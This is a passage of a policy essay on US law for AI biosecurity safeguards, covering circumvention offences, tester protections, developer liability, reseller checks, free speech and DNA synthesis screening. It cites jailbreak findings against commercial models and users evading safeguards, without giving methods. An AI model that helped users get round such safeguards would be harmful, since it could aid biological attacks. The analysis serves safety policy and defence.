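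A workable offence would therefore be narrower than section 1201. It could require proof that the user knew a biological safeguard had blocked the request and then used deception or a circumvention tool to get the same help. Giving a false identity or buying a jailbreak would count, but rephrasing an honest question would not. A civil penalty would suit most first offences. Congress could reserve prison for people who persisted or sought help with agents that federal law already controls.

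Even this version would not cover the fallback in Anthropic's chikungunya case, because a user who switches to a more permissive model may have no safeguard to circumvent.

Section 1201 also lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years for kinds of copyrighted work where the ban would hurt lawful users, after considering its effect on teaching, scholarship and research. Congress delayed the ban for two years so that the first review could happen before it took effect. A similar process could exempt public health laboratories from an offence of circumventing AI safeguards. But AI companies can adjust a safeguard within a month, so a regulator would have to grant exemptions much more often than every three years.

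So far, Congress has shown more interest in a different abuse of access. Senator Bill Hagerty's BLADE Act, which appears in Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), targets Chinese developers who copy American models by training their own on the answers, which a person seeking help with a pathogen has no need to do.

### Protection for people who test safeguards

Making it an offence to circumvent safeguards could weaken them. People planning a mass killing would mostly ignore the offence, since the killing already carries much heavier penalties. Honest testers publish under their own names and are easy to sue. If fewer of them looked for flaws, developers would hear about fewer, and attackers could use each flaw for longer.

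Computer security researchers have already worked in fear of legal threats, lawsuits and criminal penalties under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to New America's *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be a Crime*. Yet the committee that considered section 1201 of the copyright act wrote that the section should not chill legitimate encryption research and that generally available testing tools would remain legal, in a passage reproduced by Digital Law Online.

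The section's exemptions differ in how much control they give the company under test. Security testers need authorisation from the computer's owner or operator, while encryption researchers need only make a good-faith effort to get permission. The encryption rule would suit AI better. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in one commercial model, and a company that expected such a result would have a strong reason to refuse permission.

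Testers also lose both exemptions if they break another law, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under that Act for good-faith security research. But a later administration could drop this policy, and it does not stop companies from suing testers.

A new statute could protect testers who promptly reported the flaw to the developer, kept dangerous answers secure, and did not publish a working method before the developer had time to fix the flaw. Section 1201 already treats notice to the owner and careful publication as signs of good faith. In biology, the new statute should also require that testers do no laboratory work based on the answers. The notice requirement would expose most attackers who falsely claimed to be testers, because somebody collecting help for an attack is unlikely to report it to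 the company within a few days.

Testers with immunity from prosecution could still lose access, because a company could close their accounts. Congress might have to let a regulator accredit some testers and require the largest developers to give them access. OpenAI voluntarily gives some testers access through its bounty, but it chooses who takes part and does not let them publish what they find.

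### What developers should answer for

If the customer in the example released the pathogen, the victims might sue the developer. Courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's deliberate crime, but they make exceptions for crimes that the defendant should have foreseen. AISI has jailbroken every system it has tested, so a developer could hardly argue that circumvention was unforeseeable. It is harder to determine how much a developer has to do about it.

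Under the strictest rule, the developer would pay damages whenever someone evaded a safeguard and caused harm. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, which is very difficult when the developer holds all the evidence. In theory, the developer would also consider the full cost of an attack when deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

In practice, strict liability would not make developers spend enough on prevention, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If an attack would do $5 trillion of damage and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year, the expected damage is $500 million. A company worth $100 billion would lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million, and its shareholders have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Strict liability would also treat a developer whose excellent classifier failed against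 a new method the same as one that never had a classifier. Developers of open-weight models could not protect themselves once people had downloaded the weights. Companies with assets to lose would probably stop releasing such models, while those beyond the reach of American courts would continue.

A less severe rule would make developers liable only if their safeguards were unreasonably weak. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care, which normally means taking reasonable precautions against harm to others. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

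Courts could start with the testing evidence when deciding which safeguards are reasonable. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in two leading models using publicly documented techniques. A company whose model can be jailbroken with the same techniques for $58 would struggle to explain why it could not do what its competitors did. A developer whose safeguards were defeated by a previously unknown method would have a much better defence. Juries may still judge too harshly after a disaster, because warnings look obvious in hindsight.

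Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told the magazine Reason that regulation can create a "lowest common denominator" that every company meets and none exceeds, and so "a sort of false baseline of safety". He was discussing a bill about emergency shutdowns (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026), but his point applies at least as well to biological safeguards. The objection is weaker against a duty of reasonable care than against a fixed checklist, because what counts as reasonable rises when the best companies improve.

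Legislators could also reward careful companies. Sherwood Randall, in *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends tax credits, preference in government purchasing, and a "safe harbor" from liability for organisations that accept independent audits, test their systems thoroughly and screen sequences. This would give companies the certainty that a general duty of care lacks. However, a safe harbour could become the baseline that Thierer describes. It should at least expire when a company learns of a serious flaw and does not fix it.

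A third approach is to accept that some users will get past a safeguard and to judge the developer by how it responds. The developer would have to look for evasion, report serious cases and repair the safeguard by a deadline. The duty to look is essential, because a reporting duty alone favours companies that do not monitor their users. Deadlines would have to vary. A company can tighten a classifier within hours, though this causes more false alarms, but retraining a model takes longer.

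Some current bills include parts of this approach. A bill that PYMNTS covered in July would require more reporting than the FRONTIER Act, because companies would have to disclose incidents involving "potential" chemical or biological threats, which could include near misses. The Commerce Department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious threats. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the technical ability to restrict, slow, suspend or shut down their models. According to Reason, fines would run to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

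Another bipartisan group of House members released the outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The outline combines incident reporting with civil penalties and emergency powers, and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors were still taking advice on the text, so they could still make evasion by users a reportable incident.

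The best of the three approaches is probably to combine a duty of reasonable care with a duty to detect, report and repair. The duty of care covers what the developer did before the evasion, and the repair duty covers what it did afterwards. Neither does much about downloaded weights, because the only chance to act is before release. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, since companies keep and sometimes read people's conversations. A statute should limit how long they keep these conversations and what else they may use them for.

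### Resellers, hosts and identity checks

The developer in the example knew only the reseller, and Anthropic had the same problem in its orthopoxvirus case. If the law applies only to developers, anyone who wants to avoid an identity check can buy access from a reseller that doesn't require one.

Banks face a similar problem, and must verify who their customers are before handling their money. A comparable rule for AI would require anyone selling access to a model to verify their customers and to make their resellers do the same. Each seller would keep records that let the developer trace a suspicious request to a person, and would require its resellers to apply bans too. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for cloud computing, which would have required American providers to verify their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did so too.

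Congress's most detailed proposal for identity checks on chatbots, the GUARD Act, is about children. It would make chatbot companies verify their users' ages, and the judiciary committee reported it to the full Senate on 11 May (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, it would freeze existing accounts until their owners supplied verifiable age data. Users could not prove their age by typing in a birth date or by sharing an internet address or device with a verified adult.

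That last rule would be useful against shared accounts, but an age check has little value for biosecurity because an adult attacker would pass it. The check also happens when the user opens the account, so it cannot detect a dozen strangers using the account a month later. A biosecurity rule would need to require repeated checks, or require the seller to look for signs of sharing, such as tens of thousands of messages on unrelated projects within a few days.

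Identity checks also affect many people who have done nothing wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to a package of child safety bills because it expects companies facing legal risk to decide that strict age checks "across their entire platforms" are the safest course, according to Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules*. A vague biosecurity duty would create the same pressure. If a service has 10 million users and 1% of them want help with sensitive biology, a check required only for that help would affect 100,000 people. A company worried about legal risk might check all 10 million, and would then hold a large collection of identity documents that thieves would want to steal.

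A reseller should be liable if it skipped the checks, or if it knew or should have known that a customer was evading a ban. It should not be liable merely because a customer deceived it with convincing documents. The same rule could apply to companies that host open-weight models for others. This may be the only practical way to place a legal duty on anyone between such a model and its users. The rule would not cover people who run the model on their own machines.

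A banned operator can also move to another developer. Latta's proposed amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives might help, because its antitrust exemption covers information about unauthorised use of a model. Developers could warn one another about a reseller that kept returning under new names. The amendment requires recipients to have internal controls on how they use such information, but it gives a customer flagged by mistake no right to appeal.

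Sometimes the law will hold nobody responsible. The developer may have had good safeguards and repaired them quickly, the reseller may have checked a skilfully forged passport, and the user may live in a country that will not extradite them. That can be fair as far as blame is concerned, but it leaves the victims without compensation unless insurance or public money provides it.

### Free speech

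The First Amendment restricts the government, so it raises no issue when a company chooses to have its model refuse a question. First Amendment objections arise when a statute punishes people for obtaining or sharing information, or orders a company to withhold it.

Congress took these objections seriously when it considered section 842(p). Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed the provision after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. The Senate added it to the annual defence bill in 1996 and again in 1997, but negotiators removed it both times. According to the Congressional Research Service, it became law in 1999 as part of an unrelated bill for the relief of a single company. By then Congress had narrowed the text on the Justice Department's advice, so that a person who shared information without any criminal intent would break the law only if they knew that a particular recipient planned to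 use it for a crime.

The limits come mainly from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which protects even advocacy of crime unless the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In 2002, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the Supreme Court added that the government may not ban speech merely for making a crime more likely at "some indefinite future time", which is all that most biological information does.

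The usual reply to a First Amendment objection is that teaching someone to commit a specific crime is different from advocacy. Lower courts have rejected such objections in a case about instructing one person in how to make illegal drugs, and in another about teaching a group to build bombs for an expected disturbance. Both cases concerned instruction knowingly aimed at a specific crime. They support punishing a person who passes a chatbot's answers to a known attacker, but give little support to punishing someone who evaded a classifier for reasons nobody can prove.

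A government defending a circumvention offence would probably argue that it punishes deception, regardless of what the speech is about. It could cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a federal appeals court upheld section 1201's ban on circumvention tools because the ban concerned what a decryption program does, not what it expresses. That precedent fits jailbreaks less well, since they often consist of ordinary sentences. An offence that covered only biological safeguards would also depend on the subject of the request, so a court might uphold it only if it served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. Preventing a pandemic is a compelling interest, but whether the law was narrowly drawn would depend on how many harmless requests it covered.

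A statute that required developers to block a list of topics would look like censorship, although courts have not settled whether a model's answers are anybody's speech. A duty to take reasonable care against mass-casualty attacks is easier to defend because it lets developers choose the method. Legislators who want an offence that lasts should start with people who sell jailbreaks for biological misuse and users who lie about who they are, and should not criminalise researchers for publishing papers about flaws.

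### Does evasion make the law pointless?

Opponents of statutory safeguards can argue that a law relying on safeguards fails, because some users will get past any safeguard and one success is enough for a catastrophe.

AISI's record and Anthropic's cases strongly support the opening claim. The evidence is weaker for novices, who hardly appear in it. Still, it would be foolish to write a law on the assumption that no attacker could circumvent the safeguards.

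Someone who jailbreaks a model must still carry out the attack, so the claim that one success is enough is mistaken. Almost all the novices in Active Site's trial failed to complete the core tasks, even though no classifiers blocked their requests. In an invented example, 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, 10% of them can get past a safeguard, and 5% could do the laboratory work with a model's help. If those abilities are unrelated, five people can do both, compared with 50 who could get help and do the work if there were no safeguard. Five is still frightening, because a single outbreak can spread around the world, but it is much better than 50. The real reduction would be smaller if people who can get past safeguards also tend to be better at laboratory work.

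History also suggests something else holds attackers back. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises a workshop that found "no good explanation" for the near-total absence of biological attacks. Technical barriers seem low, deterrence seems weak, and the taboo against such weapons may be stronger than people assume. It is unclear whether attacks are rare because almost nobody wants to carry them out or because those who do lack the skill. If almost nobody wants to, safeguards have few people to stop. But if skill is the barrier, AI could remove it, and safeguards would matter more than the historical record suggests.

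The law could still work even if both claims were true. People judge burglary laws by how many burglaries they prevent, and do not expect them to prevent every one. A statute on safeguards can also produce reports, evidence for prosecutors and warnings to other companies after a safeguard has failed. In 1997 the Justice Department found that anyone could easily obtain detailed instructions for making bombs and weapons of mass destruction, but it still recommended a law against supplying such instructions for use in a crime.

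The futility argument is strongest when it relies on the availability of other models rather than on evasion. In the example, the safeguard stops 45 of the 50 people who could do the laboratory work with a model's help, but those 45 may download an equally good open model, which would bring the total back to 50. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense draws the more moderate conclusion that open models are among the gaps "no single intervention can close". The benefit of a statute that covers only hosted models depends on how far open models lag behind them in biology, which nobody has measured.

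A rule requiring safeguards should prevent more expected damage than it costs, but some supporters mistakenly treat any added difficulty for attackers as enough to justify one. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that would do $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion a year. A rule that prevented a tenth of that would be worth $100 million a year, which would easily justify a cost of $50 million in compliance and lost research. If most attackers could switch to another model and the rule prevented only a thousandth, it would be worth $1 million a year and would not be justified at the same cost, even though it still made an attack harder. With damage this large, assuming a slightly higher chance of attack can make almost any rule look worthwhile, so supporters should have to show how a rule would change what an attacker can get.

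Making circumvention harder can even do harm. A would-be attacker who uses a monitored service leaves records, and the company may notice and tell the authorities. If a stricter filter drives that person to a model on their own computer, the company loses its chance to catch them. The attacker must still turn the model's advice into a physical organism or toxin, though, and will usually need to buy something from a supplier to do it.

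## Controls on DNA synthesis and laboratory research

Once a person has a model's advice, a law on AI developers does nothing to stop them, but a company that makes DNA or RNA to order can still check their purchase. The company does not need to know whether the buyer used an AI model, or which one. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these companies one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and the ability to use it.

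DNA synthesis screening also applies to the output of biological design tools, most of which frontier AI laws don't cover. A DNA company sees the sequence a customer orders, whereas an AI company often sees only what a user says about a project.

### From an honour system to a federal policy

In 2002, researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and companies began looking for ways to prevent misuse. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the practices that followed as a progression of reactive steps. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and the Department of Health and Human Services issued the first comprehensive federal guidance in 2010, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

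A DNA supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers do this voluntarily, but Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips the checks may win the order.

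The Biden administration set out its funding condition in an April 2024 framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but the framework relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Trump's order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it. They missed the deadline by 15 months, and the old rules became confusing in the meantime. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that a stricter standard would start on 13 October and that the promised guidance on applying it had not been published. The White House replaced the whole framework on 5 November.

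### What the November policy requires

The new policy gives most of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the fullest account of the duties, and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds some detail on the agencies' roles.

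| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, and groups they pass it on to | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory) only from certified "Adherent Suppliers" |
| Suppliers | Send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, to a verified screener; verify customers; report unresolved concerns; keep records for at least eight years |
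| Screeners, which check the sequences | Meet NIST's standards; report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI |
| Makers of benchtop synthesisers | Sell machines that refuse any job a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use |
| NIST | Write the screening standards; maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them; test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them |
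| Department of Health and Human Services, with the Department of Agriculture | Publish a list of Adherent Suppliers |
| AI developers | None |

An AI company would come under the policy only as a buyer, if it took federal life-sciences money and ordered DNA.

The biggest change is that a government agency will test the safeguard. NIST can refuse to verify a screener that misses dangerous sequences, whereas SB 53 gives California no clear power to reject an AI developer's safeguards. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language report relaying coverage from the journal *Science*.

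A researcher who buys from the wrong supplier can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. False statements can lead to a case under the False Claims Act, as they might for the Pentagon's AI contractors. A university with hundreds of laboratories therefore has a strong reason to control purchasing centrally, although Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects much extra work for biosafety officers.

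None of this is fully working yet. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, until about 11 October 2027. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding," and Endy is unsure the money will come. If NIST verifies screeners late, researchers will have few certified suppliers to buy from, and the White House might have to postpone the buying rule or temporarily waive it.

### Who remains outside it

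Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier that will sell to them. This gap matters because most research on biological uplift concerns novices acting alone, who have no federal grants. The policy directly covers scientists whose institutions already know them and supervise their work. The Pentagon's purchasing rules for AI have much the same weakness.

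Outsiders may still face some screening, since a supplier that sells to both universities and private customers may find it easier to check everyone. Esvelt hopes the policy will push companies to do this. But nothing requires them to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for the checks. The White House says the policy should encourage screening of all orders, but NTI points out that it provides no way to achieve this.

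The rule on benchtop machines applies only to new ones. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines laboratories already own. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but does not require them to. Gronvall also notes that scientists have many ways of altering DNA without synthesising it from scratch, so even perfect screening would not cover every method. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against a pandemic of any origin.

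Foreign suppliers are the other large group. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which adds that Chinese AI models are more often open and are worse at withholding dangerous biological information. A user could therefore find both a weakly safeguarded model and an unscreened supplier in the same country. Foreign companies that want to sell to American universities will need certification, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that such conditions on access to the US market could spread screening faster than diplomacy would. That seems plausible for large exporters but much less so for small suppliers that sell only at home. The European Commission has also included gene synthesis screening in its proposed biotechnology legislation, according to ARI (2026).

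### Sequences that AI has redesigned

Similarity-based screening software works best when a threat resembles something in its database. People can use AI to change a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function, and the new sequence may no longer resemble anything in the database.

A study in *Science* in October 2025 confirmed this weakness. In tests on computers, some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past the software that suppliers use, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The study did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared.

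The repair was encouraging and came much faster than any statute could have required, but it doesn't show how well screening works today. A fix protects a supplier only once the supplier installs it, and software that catches designs from 2025 may miss those from a later tool. Hindustan Times argues that somebody has to pay for regular updates, check that they work and make sure that suppliers use them. Under the November policy, NIST will do the checking for certified suppliers, but nobody has that duty for the rest.

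The standard due on 13 October would have dealt with the problem more directly. It called for suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, regardless of what they resemble. This is the right aim, but predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is far harder than spotting a resemblance, and a supplier that is unsure will hold up more legitimate orders. AI may help here too. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a *Wired* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Such a tool might suit benchtop machines that run offline, if independent tests confirm the company's claim.

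### Rules on the research itself

A second federal policy, dated 20 July 2026, applies before the order screening stage, when a scientist plans a project or applies for funding. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Research on a biological agent fits this term if it aims at, achieves or seriously risks certain outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, and the consequences for society could be grave.

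Earlier policies applied mainly to listed pathogens, but this one can apply to any biological agent. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding must assess all their life-sciences projects, including those nobody had considered risky, and must monitor some work that the government does not fund. Projects that might fall under the ban can still get funding after further review, including by an independent, government-wide body. The penalties resemble those in the screening policy.

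The policy is less clear about purely computational work. Its definition depends on research "involving a biological agent", and a group that trains a design tool on protein data has no agent in its laboratory. Read literally, the funding ban would probably not apply until somebody physically made what the tool designed. A stricter reading is possible for projects on a particular virus. If a team used a computer to look for changes that would make bird flu spread more easily, it would be seeking one of the listed outcomes, and an agency could say that the work involved bird flu even though nobody handled the virus. The title of Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) suggests that the government plans to monitor AI in this field, which is much milder than a ban.

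There are reasonable arguments for regulating computational work less strictly. Vaccine researchers need to predict how viruses might change, and somebody still has to make and test a design before it can do harm. The administration also wants more AI in biology, and made biotechnology a priority of the Genesis Mission, its programme to speed up science with AI. But once a group publishes a dangerous design, people whom the policy doesn't bind can copy it. A review before publication is the last chance to prevent that, and it would hinder research less than a ban. Agencies had up to 120 days to write their guidance, and they could use it to specify which computational projects need such a review.

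Review requirements tied to federal funding largely do not affect private AI companies. A federally funded university group might have to submit its design tool for institutional review, while a company with no federal funding could build the same tool without review.

### The campaign for a statute

On 3 June 2026, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials published an open letter calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the Nobel laureate David Baker, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. They wanted the same rules for every manufacturer and records that would let investigators trace an order, and asked Congress to act in the current session.

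AI executives can easily support this because the costs fall mainly on DNA suppliers. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), and their support counts for more because they would have to pay for the checks. They would also benefit, since a universal rule would stop careless competitors from undercutting them. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks.

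Congress has two main bills. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January, with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, as his partner. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also set up a testing ground for biosecurity tools at NIST and require the government to review its scattered biosecurity powers, then start filling the gaps as far as current law allows.

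The House bill, H.R. 10197, also has support from both parties. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee when it was introduced on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill has become law, and both will expire in early January unless they pass before then.

NTI wants the sponsors to merge their bills early in the new Congress. The combined bill it proposes would cover every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, regardless of the customer. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test whether screening catches AI-designed sequences. The reviews matter because design tools change quickly, and a screening method named in statute could remain the legal standard after it no longer caught many dangerous sequences.

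The same committee has H.R. 10197 and the FRONTIER Act, so its members could combine screening and the duties on AI developers in one law. But that could tie screening, which has unusually wide support, to the dispute over preempting state AI laws, so passing it separately looks safer. California's Assembly Bill 1864 seeks similar requirements at the state level, though Gammack fears that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

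The executive branch may be able to do a little more by itself, but a duty on every private supplier almost certainly needs a statute. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked the White House science office what extra authority it would need from Congress.

### How much two layers stop

Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts to get AI help with a weapon and then order the DNA for it. In this invented example, AI safeguards stop 90% of the attempts, and screening of DNA orders would also stop 90% if it faced all 1,000. About 10 attempts would get past both controls if the two failed independently, but 100 would if screening missed the same attempts that the AI safeguards missed.

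| Situation | Left after AI safeguards | Left after screening | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two controls fail independently | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| Half of those who beat the AI safeguards also beat screening | 100 | 50 | 5% |
| The same skilled users beat both | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| Everyone uses an open model with no safeguards | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Everyone uses an open model and a supplier that does not screen | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

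The usual argument for layering safeguards relies on the case in the first row, where two safeguards that each fail one time in ten both fail one time in a hundred. In the third row, adding AI safeguards to screening stops no additional people, because screening would already stop everyone the AI safeguards stop.

Real attackers probably fall between these two rows. A novice with no laboratory or institution is likely to struggle with both controls. A scientist at a recognised institute, like several of the users that Anthropic caught, can describe a project plausibly and may also look like a respectable customer to a DNA supplier. Design tools also link the layers, since a user who gets unrestricted help from one might obtain a sequence that screening software does not recognise. Layered controls therefore protect best against the people uplift researchers worry about most, and less well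 against a state programme.

AI safeguards and DNA synthesis screening are less likely to fail together if they depend on different evidence. An AI company can look at weeks of conversation, while a screener examines the DNA sequence. If both relied mostly on the same proof of identity, one good forgery could defeat both.

Coverage may matter even more than accuracy. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the targets that the funder Sentinel Bio has set for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened, and 90% of those caught a given dangerous order, an order sent to a random supplier would still get through 28% of the time. Raising the screeners' success rate to 99% would reduce that to about 21%, whereas having every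 supplier screen, with no better software, would reduce it to 10%. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen would not choose at random, so the advantage of covering every supplier is larger than these figures suggest.
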